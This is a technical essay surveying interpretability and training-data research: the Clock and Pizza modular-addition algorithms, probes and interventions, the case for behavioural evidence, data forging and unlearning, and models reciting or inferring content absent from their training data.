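In addition modulo 12, numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. The researchers focused on two highly accurate networks. Model B is an ordinary one-layer transformer. Model A has constant attention, so it always combines the two numbers in the same proportions.

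Both networks represent each number $t$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $wt$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. The numbers go round the circle in their usual order if $k$ is 1, and in the order 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on if $k$ is 17. According to Zhong and colleagues, the networks differ in what they do next.

Model B uses an algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described earlier and that Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock*:

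1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle, at the points $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$.
2. Add the two angles by means of the identities $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and $\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$.
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$, and choose the candidate with the highest score.

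On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The second step has to multiply a number that depends on $a$ by a number that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, but only if it varies with the input, so Model A needs another method. Zhong and colleagues call it the *Pizza*:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle as before.
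2. Take the point halfway between them, which is
$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$
3. Double the angle of this midpoint, using only absolute values.
4. Score each candidate $c$ by how well it matches the doubled angle, and choose the best.

The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at an angle of 15°, about 0.26 of the way from the centre to the rim. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies at 195°, about 0.71 of the way out. The two midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Doubling 15° gives 30°, and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same angle, so both pairs give the answer 1. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices.

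The doubling works because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, with an error of at most about 0.17. ReLU units can produce an absolute value easily, since $|z| = r(z) + r(-z)$. The final scores of the two algorithms are:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor weakens the method when two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 9 and 3 are exactly opposite, and so are 10 and 4. Both midpoints fall on the centre, so the method cannot distinguish the two pairs, although their answers are 0 and 2. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but for the pairs closest to opposite, the factor drops to about 0.027 and the scores become almost useless. Model A compensates by using several circles with different values of $k$, because pairs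 that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted Model A to one circle, it answered 32.8 per cent of the questions correctly. With three circles, it answered 91.4 per cent correctly, and Model B answered all of them correctly.

### Telling the two apart

We can tell which formula a model uses from the scores it gives the correct answers, but not from the answers alone. The correct answer always gets the same score under the Clock formula, while under the Pizza formula its score depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$. Zhong and colleagues group the questions by $a - b$, measure how much the correct answer's score varies within each group, and divide the average of these variations by the variation over all questions. A result near 0 means that the distance explains almost all of the variation, as in the Pizza formula. The result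 was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

The other test requires access to the weights. It compares the effect on the score of slightly moving the stored point for $a$ with the effect of moving the stored point for $b$ in the same way. The Pizza uses only the midpoint, so the two effects are the same. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the result was 0.99 for Model A and 0.33 for Model B.

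So someone who sees only the chosen answers cannot tell these networks apart, even by asking all 3,481 questions, while someone who sees the output probabilities has a good chance of doing so. The sceptic's claim that different computations can give the same outputs is true here if "outputs" means the chosen answers, but false if it means the probabilities. Many commercial chat systems show only the text, so their users lack the more informative probabilities.

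### What decides which one appears

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that mixed ordinary attention with constant attention, varying the share of ordinary attention between 0 and 1. Above a certain share, most networks were Clocks by these tests, and below it most were Pizzas. Wider networks needed a larger share to become Clocks. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the parts of the network that carry out the Pizza computation more than it strengthens attention.

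The architecture was therefore the main thing that varied here. Zhong and colleagues write that changing the initialisation can also lead to a different algorithm, and networks near the boundary may combine Clock and Pizza. Away from the boundary, though, someone who knew the architecture could make a good guess at which of the two a network uses without examining it.

That guess would have to assume that the network uses circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks passed the researchers' strict test for circular arrangements, as did around 10 per cent of the networks with two to four layers. The rest placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these arrangements for later. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, cites seven studies in calling the circle a robust regularity of networks that learn modular addition.

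The values of $k$ in Model A's three main circles, 17, 3 and 44, were up to chance. Multiplying every number in the complete addition table modulo 59 by 7 gives the same table in another order, because $7a + 7b = 7(a+b)$, but it changes a circle with $k = 17$ into one with $k = 1$. Nothing in the complete table can therefore favour one value of $k$ over another, and the choice has to come from the initialisation or the order of the data. (A training set that leaves out some of the sums could make some values slightly more likely.) Finding $k = 17$ in the weights would reveal almost nothing about the data.

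When the available solutions are not mirror images of each other, training may strongly favour one of them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many settings of the weights fit equally well. Suppose that training on $n$ examples could end near a simple solution $U$ or a complex solution $V$. The theory gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of $U$, leaving out smaller terms, as

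$$\ln \frac{P(U)}{P(V)} \approx n\,(\ell_V - \ell_U) + (\lambda_V - \lambda_U) \ln n$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss of a solution and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. A solution has a low $\lambda$ if many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. Say that the complex solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a $\lambda$ higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives −1 + 69, so the simple solution wins easily. With a million it gives −1,000 + 138, and the complex one wins. The changeover comes at about 117,000 examples.

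In the underspecified case, the two losses are equal, so the first term vanishes and the simpler solution becomes more probable relative to the other as the data increase. This is a problem for the sceptic's argument, which requires training to produce the rival computations about equally often. However, the formula describes idealised statistical inference over all settings of the weights at once. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent need not reach the settings that are most probable under this inference.

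### A dispute about the Clock

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat the two algorithms as versions of one strategy, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder leaves several candidates, and only one number is in both lists. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are neighbours on that circle, and the sets for different circles overlap at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of circles grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

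In a later paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, a Clock and a Pizza. They looked at the units just after the attention layer. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs of inputs with the same sum would land on the same point, and the points would form a circle. In both networks they instead found a filled disc, which is the pattern that midpoints make. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

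Their argument rests on a formula for what each unit receives as its input,

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed shifts. It contains one term for $a$ and one for $b$, but no product of the two, and the Clock needs that product. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that when the two shifts are equal, the inputs to all the units together contain only the information in the midpoint. McCracken and colleagues had found that the formula fits first-layer units well in every architecture they tried.

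This is strong evidence against the simplest account of what Model B does. But a shared disc in one layer does not by itself explain why the networks differed so much in Zhong and colleagues' tests. Part of the dispute is also about how much detail the definition of "algorithm" should include. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. A programmer might say that the programs use the same algorithm or different ones, depending on the purpose.

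### What a probe can read

Experts with full access to two tiny networks disagree about what those networks compute, which raises the question of how good the methods for looking inside a model are. One common method is the *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal state. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) used probes on a small recurrent-depth model, which runs its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. He distinguishes three things that researchers easily confuse, namely what the model answers, what a probe can decode from its state, and what the model computes. His experiments measure only the first two.

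The questions were about an invented world with fixed entities and relations. A three-hop question starts from one entity and follows three relations, as in "Who is the teacher of the neighbour of Ann's mother?" Lam-Muir trained one model on questions in opaque symbols and another on the same kind of questions in English-like sentences. The symbol model needed 70 epochs (rounds of training) after the previous stage to get more than 95 per cent of unseen three-hop questions right, and the sentence model needed 13,055. Because there was only one model for each wording, we can't tell how much of this gap is due to the random seed.

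The model with sentences then mastered four-hop questions in only eight more epochs. It may have built something during the long three-hop stage that it could reuse, although it never got more than 3 of 40 four-hop questions right in that stage. Lam-Muir argues that the model's answers alone cannot show whether it did.

He therefore probed the models' states on questions that they could not yet answer. There were 40 possible answers, so blind guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. For the model with sentences, the probe picked the right answer 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent for a method that used only how common each answer was. When he shuffled the data 1,000 times, 12 of the shuffles did at least as well as the real data. The result for the model with symbols was clearer, at 10.2 per cent against 4.6, and no shuffle matched it. Some information about the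 answer was apparently present before the model could give it. But the model may not have been using that information, because a probe can pick up traces that play no part in the computation.

Lam-Muir had also planned to follow the probe's accuracy during training, but could not do so properly. A question counted only as long as the model got it wrong, so the questions it learned kept dropping out of the sample. He concludes that to find out what the model computes, one has to change its internal state and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

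### Several explanations for one network

Changing the internal state is a much stronger test than reading it, but more than one explanation may still pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found this when they trained networks small enough to try every candidate explanation of a given kind. One of their examples computes XOR, a function of two inputs $A$ and $B$ that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One can build XOR as "$A$ or $B$, but not both" or as "$A$ without $B$, or $B$without $A$". The two versions always give the same answers but have different intermediate results.

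Suppose a researcher thinks a certain unit in the network holds the value of "$A$ or $B$". To test this, she runs the network on (0, 0), where the value should be 0, and on (1, 0), where it should be 1. She then runs it on (0, 0) again, but overwrites the unit's activity with its activity from the (1, 0) run. If the explanation is right, the rest of the network should compute its output as if "$A$ or $B$" were true and "$A$ and $B$" were false, so the output should change from 0 to 1. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, and a perfect explanation scores 1.

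Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms for the XOR network, which had two hidden layers of three units each. Each algorithm scored 1 at several places in the network. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, first looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that does the whole job on its own, and then interpreting its units. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several consistent ways.

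Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but these may both be correct, because a network can hold the same value in two places. The conflict is harder to dismiss when two different algorithms both pass every test. Even then, the weights completely determine the numerical steps. The open question is which short description of those steps to prefer, and there may be no further fact about which one the network "really" uses.

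One reply is that interventions rule out many more explanations when there is more to predict. XOR has only four inputs, which gives 16 ways to pair one run with another, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 inputs and about 12 million pairings. Zhong and colleagues' experiment with single circles was also an intervention, and it distinguished their two networks. With only one circle left, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza formula predicts, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the distance. This is good evidence that Model A does not use the Clock.

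But an intervention can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of. Méloux and colleagues point out that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test. The Pizza algorithm was unknown until 2023, so before then a researcher who had only the Clock in mind would have had nothing to compare it with. They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for some purposes. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably.

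### The case for behavioural evidence

Philosophers have raised a related objection to relying on internal evidence alone. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers often look for these with probes, such as classifiers trained to distinguish a model's internal states on true statements from its states on false ones. One early classifier trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, so it had not learned to detect truth in general. Later work has overcome some of these difficulties, but Friedman and Duede think a deeper one remains.

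They illustrate it with the distinction between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may proceed as if her client is innocent without believing it. Either state could guide what she says in court, and a probe that detects whether a system treats a claim as true would respond to both. Unlike belief, which follows the evidence, acceptance changes with the situation and the stakes. To find out which one a system has, a researcher must change the stakes and the evidence separately and observe what the system does.

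Friedman and Duede make the same point with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through an electric field, and researchers at first studied them with signals that covered the whole fish. When researchers watched the fish hunt, they found that prey produce much more local signals. They then used local signals in their experiments and discovered a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed.

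Friedman and Duede's examples concern mental states, and the same may not hold for arithmetic. Thorough enough interventions might identify an algorithm without evidence from behaviour in new situations. Friedman and Duede do not oppose research on the insides of models, but they claim that observations of behaviour across many contexts should supply the hypotheses and help rule out rivals.

Something like that happened with modular addition. One of the first signs that Model A did not use the Clock came from its outputs. It gave the correct answer a lower score when the two numbers were far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues could see this pattern because they had plotted the score for all 3,481 questions. A researcher can try only a few of a language model's possible inputs, and could easily choose ones on which the rival explanations agree.

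## Different data, the same weights

The model $y = wx$ can also illustrate how two different batches come to have the same effect. Under squared error, an example $(x, y)$ has the slope $2x(wx - y)$. Start at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and compare these two batches:

| Batch | Slopes at $w = 0$ | Average at $w = 0$ | Average at $w = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(1, 2), (1, 4)} | −4 and −8 | −6 | −4.8 |
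| {(1, 3), (3, 1)} | −6 and −6 | −6 | 0 |

Either batch moves the weight from 0 to 0.6, so someone who sees only those two values can't tell which batch the training program used. But on the next step, the first batch would move the weight to 1.08, while the second would leave it at 0.6.

The average slope of a batch is $2(w\,\overline{x^2} - \overline{xy})$, where a bar stands for the average over the batch. The average of $xy$ is 3 in both batches, so their slopes are equal when $w$ is zero, even though the average of $x^2$ is 1 in the first and 5 in the second. The batch {(1, 3), (1, 3)} has the same two averages as the first, so it could replace it at any weight. The gradient of a network with several layers does not generally reduce to a couple of averages. A substitute that works at one step will usually fail at the next, so forging a whole log generally takes a new substitute for every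 step.

The sceptic needs two datasets, one with logic puzzles and one without. Whether forging can supply them depends on how closely the substitutes have to match and where they come from.

### Which models a dataset could have produced

For Thudi and colleagues, as explained earlier, a dataset $D$ could have produced a model if some log of batches from $D$ leads to it and passes a step-by-step check. If $g(w, x)$ stands for the weights that the update rule computes from weights $w$ and batch $x$, a log is valid when, at every step,

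$$\lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, x_t) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where the double bars measure distance and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. A second dataset $D'$ *forges* $D$ if, for every error-free log of $D$, there is a valid log of $D'$ with exactly the same sequence of weights. With a tolerance of zero, two datasets can forge each other exactly when they can produce the same sequences of weights.

With a tolerance above zero, the definition can accept substitute data that would produce very different weights if someone trained on it from the beginning. The check restarts from the recorded weights at each step, so errors don't carry over as they would in actual training. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives a case with one weight and two good solutions, at −2 and 2. Training starts almost exactly between them and takes 20 steps. Changing the first training example from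 −0.5 to 0.2 sends the weight to 2 instead of −2.

Dixit and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if the loss is bowl-shaped, the steps are small enough, and the substitute's gradient stays close enough to the original's each time the example recurs. The final weights then differ by less than the two gradients did when the substitute was first used. A deep network's loss is not bowl-shaped overall, so passing the check does not guarantee that training on the log's data would lead to the same model.

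### Why large batches resemble each other

Two opinion polls of a million people each will give nearly the same result even if nobody took part in both. Thudi and colleagues' main theorem applies the same idea to batches. It assumes that both datasets consist of batches of $b$ examples, drawn independently from the same source, and that each batch's update is the average of its examples' updates.

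Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the update for a single example, added up over all the weights. The variance for a batch is then $\sigma^2/b$. By Chebyshev's inequality, a batch's update lies $\varepsilon$ or more from the overall average with a probability of at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$. If two batches both lie closer than that, they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Thudi and colleagues combine these probabilities over all steps and all logs, and conclude that $D'$ forges $D$ with tolerance $2\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

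$$\left[\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{b\varepsilon^2}\right)\left(1 - \left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{b\varepsilon^2}\right)^{n}\right)\right]^{m\alpha}$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the largest variance at any weights in the logs, $n$ is the number of batches in $D'$, $m$ is the largest number of steps in a log, and $\alpha$ is the number of logs that $D$ can produce. For any tolerance above zero, the probability approaches 1 as the batch size grows without limit.

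At realistic batch sizes, the formula gives only a very weak guarantee. If the fraction $\sigma_{\max}^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$ is 1/10,000, the guaranteed probability for a single log of 1,000 steps is about 0.90. But a dataset of only ten batches, used in any order for 100 steps, can give $10^{100}$ different logs, for which the guaranteed probability is practically zero.

The theorem's assumption that both datasets come from the same source is a bigger problem for the sceptic. If one passage in a thousand is a logic puzzle, large batches from either dataset will contain puzzles at about that rate. The theorem then implies that the weights may not reveal *which* puzzles were in the training data, but it gives no reason to think that data without puzzles could have had the same effect.

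Thudi and colleagues claim that even datasets with no example in common can lead to the same weights. They base this on a further theorem that almost any dataset is contained in a larger one that a completely separate dataset can forge. The theorem requires that any particular example has zero probability of being drawn. This is reasonable for measurements that vary continuously, but not for text, because every passage of a given length has some chance of turning up again.

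### The experiment on handwritten digits

Thudi and colleagues tested whether close matches exist in practice by training LeNet5, a small image classifier, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For training steps whose batch included a particular image, they looked for batches without that image that led to almost the same weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the recorded weights and those recomputed from the substitute batches was around $10^{-6}$. It stayed below $10^{-4}$ when all the substitutes came from a random set of only 1,000 images, about a sixtieth of the collection. Batch size mattered most, as the theorem would suggest.

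Thudi and colleagues call these initial results. They replaced steps sampled from different points in training rather than whole runs. They usually removed one image and left thousands of similar digits, so a batch without one handwritten seven could still contain many others.

Thudi and colleagues draw a conclusion about *machine unlearning*, the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Privacy law in the European Union gives people a right to have their data erased, and retraining a large model after every request would be very expensive. Many researchers had therefore tried to adjust the existing weights until they were close to what retraining without the data would give. But if training without the data could have produced the existing weights, the model counts as "unlearned" before anyone has changed it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that "unlearned"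 can only describe the procedure that produced the weights, not the weights themselves, so a developer who claims to have unlearned something has to let outsiders verify which procedure they ran.

### Is the match close enough?

An error of $10^{-6}$ is hard to judge by its size alone because it scales with the learning rate. With the same gradients and a learning rate ten times smaller, it would have been $10^{-7}$. It is better to compare the error with how much the result varies when someone repeats a step with the same data.

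Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. With two significant digits, 10 + 0.4 rounds to 10, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 10. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.8, and 10 + 0.8 rounds to 11. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the result can vary between runs.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this noise in four networks by recomputing each step ten times. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the largest discrepancy was about $10^{-6}$, in a transformer with 657,758 weights that classified film reviews. For LeNet, the noise was about $10^{-8}$ on the same graphics card and $10^{-7}$ on a different one. These values are 10 to 100 times smaller than the smallest substitution errors in the earlier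 experiment.

Substitutes did worse when they had to replace a whole batch. With 32-bit arithmetic, their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest hardware noise in every network, including the transformer. In bfloat16, a less precise format that produces more noise, their errors were still about 100 times the largest hardware noise.

Replacing a single example produced an error that ranged from about ten times the noise to nearly 100,000 times, though in bfloat16 it could be as small as the noise. Suliman and colleagues found that the error depended on how well the network already predicted the example. When the loss on an example is low, its gradient is small, and another example with a small gradient works just as well. When the loss is high, as it often is early in training, they found no good substitute. If this holds more widely, the easiest examples to replace are those from which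 the model has little left to learn, so a sceptic would probably struggle to replace the examples that taught the model an ability.

The noise also depends on the equipment, so no single tolerance suits every case. When Suliman and colleagues made the software add numbers in a fixed order, the noise disappeared on the same card but rose to about $10^{-6}$ between two different cards. A check calibrated on one card could therefore reject an accurate log from the other.

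### Exact matches

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) give conditions under which a training step cannot be forged, meaning that no other data could have produced it. These conditions can be checked efficiently at a recorded point in training, and they held at every point the team sampled. Baluta has presented such a test as a way for courts to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

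According to Suliman and colleagues, this work assumes that repeating a step should give zero error, since the computation is deterministic given the original random seeds, software and hardware. Their measurements support this when all three are available, but they consider it unrealistic to demand zero error in every case. They also point out that the proof covers only the kinds of substitute that earlier researchers had tried, which were drawn from the existing dataset, so examples from elsewhere might match exactly.

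Adding a second adjustable number $c$ to the $y = wx$ model, so that it predicts $y = wx + c$, shows why exact matches between single examples are hard to find. At $w = c = 0$, an example has a slope of $-2xy$ for $w$ and $-2y$ for $c$. The examples (1, 3) and (3, 1) both have a slope of −6 for $w$, but their slopes for $c$ are −6 and −2. Dividing the first slope by the second gives $x$, and dividing the second by −2 gives $y$, so the gradient identifies the example. Suliman and colleagues also prove that in fully connected classifiers, where every unit takes input from all units of the previous layer, no two different examples with ordinary labels have the same gradient.

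Averaging over a batch loses some of this information. In the model with $c$, the batch {(1, 3), (3, 1)} no longer matches {(1, 2), (1, 4)}, because the average slopes for $c$ are −4 and −6. But {(1, 3), (1, 3)} still does. For larger networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that a batch has infinitely many exact substitutes if

$$d\,b > d_1(d + b)$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $d_1$ the number of units in the first hidden layer. With 32 MNIST images, each of 784 pixels, and eight hidden units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528. The condition fails once the layer has 31 units or more, though exact substitutes might still exist.

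These substitutes may contain any real numbers, while an actual image contains only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. Nobody knows an efficient way to find exact matches among valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding them may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. The restriction would be at least as severe for text, since tokens are also discrete.

In the original model without $c$, the exact substitutes for (1, 3) at $w = 0$ are all the points where $xy = 3$, such as (3, 1) and (2, 1.5). These points form a curve, which has no area. Dixit and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression with any number of inputs and for a network with one layer of ReLU units. In both cases, if the original example has a non-zero gradient, its exact substitutes have *measure zero*, meaning that they take up none of the volume of the space of possible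 examples. In linear regression with an added constant like $c$, such an example has no exact substitutes other than itself.

Approximate substitutes take up a small but nonzero volume. Dixit and colleagues prove an upper limit on this volume for these models, and for small tolerances the limit shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^d$. With ten inputs, making the tolerance ten times stricter lowers the limit by a factor of ten billion. Someone who deliberately solves the equations may therefore find a match that random sampling would almost never produce. However, volume is meaningful only for inputs that vary continuously. For text, one would have to count passages, which these proofs do not cover.

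### What "unlearned" should mean

The standard definition of unlearning is already about procedures to some extent. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, state it as a comparison between two random processes. One retrains from scratch without the unwanted examples, and the other modifies the existing model. For every set $R$ of possible weights, the definition requires

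$$P(\text{retrained} \in R) \le e^{k}\,P(\text{modified} \in R) + \delta$$

and the same with the two processes swapped. If $k$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5 per cent.

This definition requires retraining to produce weights like the existing ones about as often as the modification does, so showing that retraining could produce them is not enough. Thudi and colleagues answer that one could choose how often each substitute batch appears so that the two distributions match. But this would replace ordinary random sampling with sampling designed to give a particular result, and the definition compares models under one fixed learning procedure.

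Triantafillou and colleagues raise a different objection, that researchers use "unlearning" for two separate goals. They propose *untraining* for removing the effect of particular examples, which is what the formula describes. *Unlearning* would mean removing a whole behaviour or concept, so that the result resembles a model trained without any example of it. Suppose researchers train a model on 10,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles. If they untrain a hundred of them, the model should still solve most of that hundred, since it could have learned how from the other 9,900. If they make it unlearn knights-and-knaves puzzles altogether, it should do no better than a model that never saw one.

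This second goal assumes that someone can identify which examples produced the behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no natural set of examples behind a more general ability, such as detecting edges in images. Logical reasoning may be another case, because ordinary arguments, proofs and computer programs could all contribute to it.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that we should define unlearning by what a model produces. Under their definition, a developer might guarantee that a system reveals a certain person's private information at most 1 per cent of the time. They would prefer a model that was trained on the information but has that guarantee to one that was never trained on it but might reveal it anyway.

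One reason Alkhatib and colleagues give is that retraining does not always remove the unwanted behaviour. An image generator trained on openly licensed pictures, none of which they say showed SpongeBob SquarePants, still produced pictures of him. Another is that small changes in weights can have large effects. They flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers. This changed the weights as a whole by at most 2 per cent, but accuracy fell by between 12 and 82 percentage points. These weight changes were far larger than the errors in the forging experiments, but they show that models with similar weights can behave differently.

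Alkhatib and colleagues' use of forging is less convincing. They describe the original and forged training histories as identical, but Thudi and colleagues allow a small error at each step, and Suliman and colleagues found those errors to be larger than hardware noise. Alkhatib and colleagues also discuss the objection that data-protection law is mainly about how companies process data, so a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy it. They reply that unlearning has other purposes too, and that separate work on the weights should address where a model's data came from. A model can meet their definition of "unlearned" whether or not it was trained on the data in question, so meeting the definition isn't evidence about its training history.

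### "Could have" and "probably did"

Suppose a developer publishes a full training log, and recomputing the steps reproduces the recorded weights to within hardware noise. We would expect this match if the log is honest. Given the evidence from Suliman and colleagues, such a close match would be very surprising if the listed data were ordinary examples that were not used in training. The likelihood ratio therefore strongly favours the log, although nobody has proved that other data could not have passed the same check. According to Dixit and colleagues, any substitute data that passed would have to differ so much from natural data that statistical tests could in principle detect it.

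Most people asking about a language model's training data have no such log. With only the final weights, they also have to consider histories that pass through different intermediate weights. Forging doesn't cover these, because it keeps every recorded step. Suliman and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can use ordinary training steps to construct two such histories that end at the same weights. Counting shows that enormous numbers of rival histories exist, but not how often normal training on normal text would follow one.

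Language models are also very different from the models in these experiments. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has about 12,000 times as many weights as the transformer that classified film reviews, and that transformer did not have to generate text. Features of language-model training such as large batches and low-precision arithmetic might make close substitutes easier to find, but a substitute would also have to match billions of slopes at once over a great many steps, which might make finding one harder. The large-batch theorem does not cover Adam, because Adam's step is not the average of the steps that the individual examples would give, although two batches with exactly the same average gradient would still lead to the same step. Testing directly for close substitutes at full scale may be impossible, and Suliman and colleagues say the same of recomputing every step for large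 transformers trained on web-scale data.

Even if close substitutes turned out to be common in language models, they would support the sceptic's case only if they came from text without any logic puzzles. Replacing one puzzle with another, or one handwritten seven with another, leaves the model with the same kind of evidence to learn from. To find out how often an ability appears without that kind of evidence, researchers have to remove it from the training data and train the model again.

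## Experiments in which abilities appear without matching examples

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that continues a text word for word, such as a newspaper article, must have had that text in its training data. They took text that models could recite, removed it from the training data, and trained again from scratch.

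### Removed text that models still recite

Researchers trained several models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, on about 34 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model of the same size on the rest.

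How much the retrained models could still recite depended on what the researchers counted as a copy. They deleted any stretch of text that shared an *n-gram*, a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, with a passage. With $n = 50$, this removed only exact copies of a whole passage, and the models still completed up to 40 per cent of the passages. With $n = 5$, they completed about 1 per cent.

Near-copies seem to account for much of the difference. The researchers picked a few surviving passages at random, searched the original training data for text that differed by fewer than 20 edits, and found near-copies of every one. After the strictest deletion, more of the surviving passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having stored that passage.

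These percentages give rough likelihood ratios. The researchers chose passages that the original model completed, so its completion rate is 100 per cent. If a model trained on everything except the exact copies completes 40 per cent, then a completion is at most 2.5 times as likely when the exact passage was in the training data as when only the exact copies were missing. At 1 per cent, the ratio could be as high as 100. For passages like these, recitation is strong evidence that something very similar was in the training data, but weak evidence that the passage itself was.

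Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching models a text without showing it to them intact. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and made 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one experiment, they gave each token a 50 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. After fine-tuning on the corrupted versions, even a model with half a billion weights could recite the original exactly. A search of the fine-tuning data for 50-token matches with the original would almost certainly find none, although the corrupted versions together contain the whole text.

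### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distances between known cities and a place called, for example, City 50337. It is 2,300 kilometres from Istanbul, 9,000 from Seoul and 10,200 from Lima. These distances are enough to work out that the place is Paris, but no document in the fine-tuning data said so in any wording, or gave any information about the place except distances and compass directions. The researchers left out all known cities within 2,000 kilometres and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not match the distances with figures from its original training.

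The researchers repeated this with ten models, each trained on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a number stood for, the models answered without writing out any reasoning and were right 56 per cent of the time. They could also use the city's identity to choose a typical food from a list. The wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, and the models gave the right answer an average probability of 57 per cent.

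A model might output "Paris" only because fine-tuning had made that answer more likely for any question. To check this, the researchers measured how probable the same answer was when they asked about one of the other hidden places. The correct answer was consistently more probable when they asked about the place it matched.

In another task, the models had to learn from individual flips how often a coin lands heads. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time, so no single training example could reveal the answer. The models often failed to state the right figure, but for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, the researchers could tell from the model's probabilities which of the two coins it had been trained on.

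A third task used arithmetic functions with meaningless names. Each training example gave a single result, such as that the function turns 19 into 6. The models then wrote a correct definition (here, divide by three and round down) 43 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the researchers asked about a different function. The models also did well with functions such as $x + 883$, which must be much rarer in ordinary training text than simple functions, so it seems unlikely that familiarity with common functions fully explains the results.

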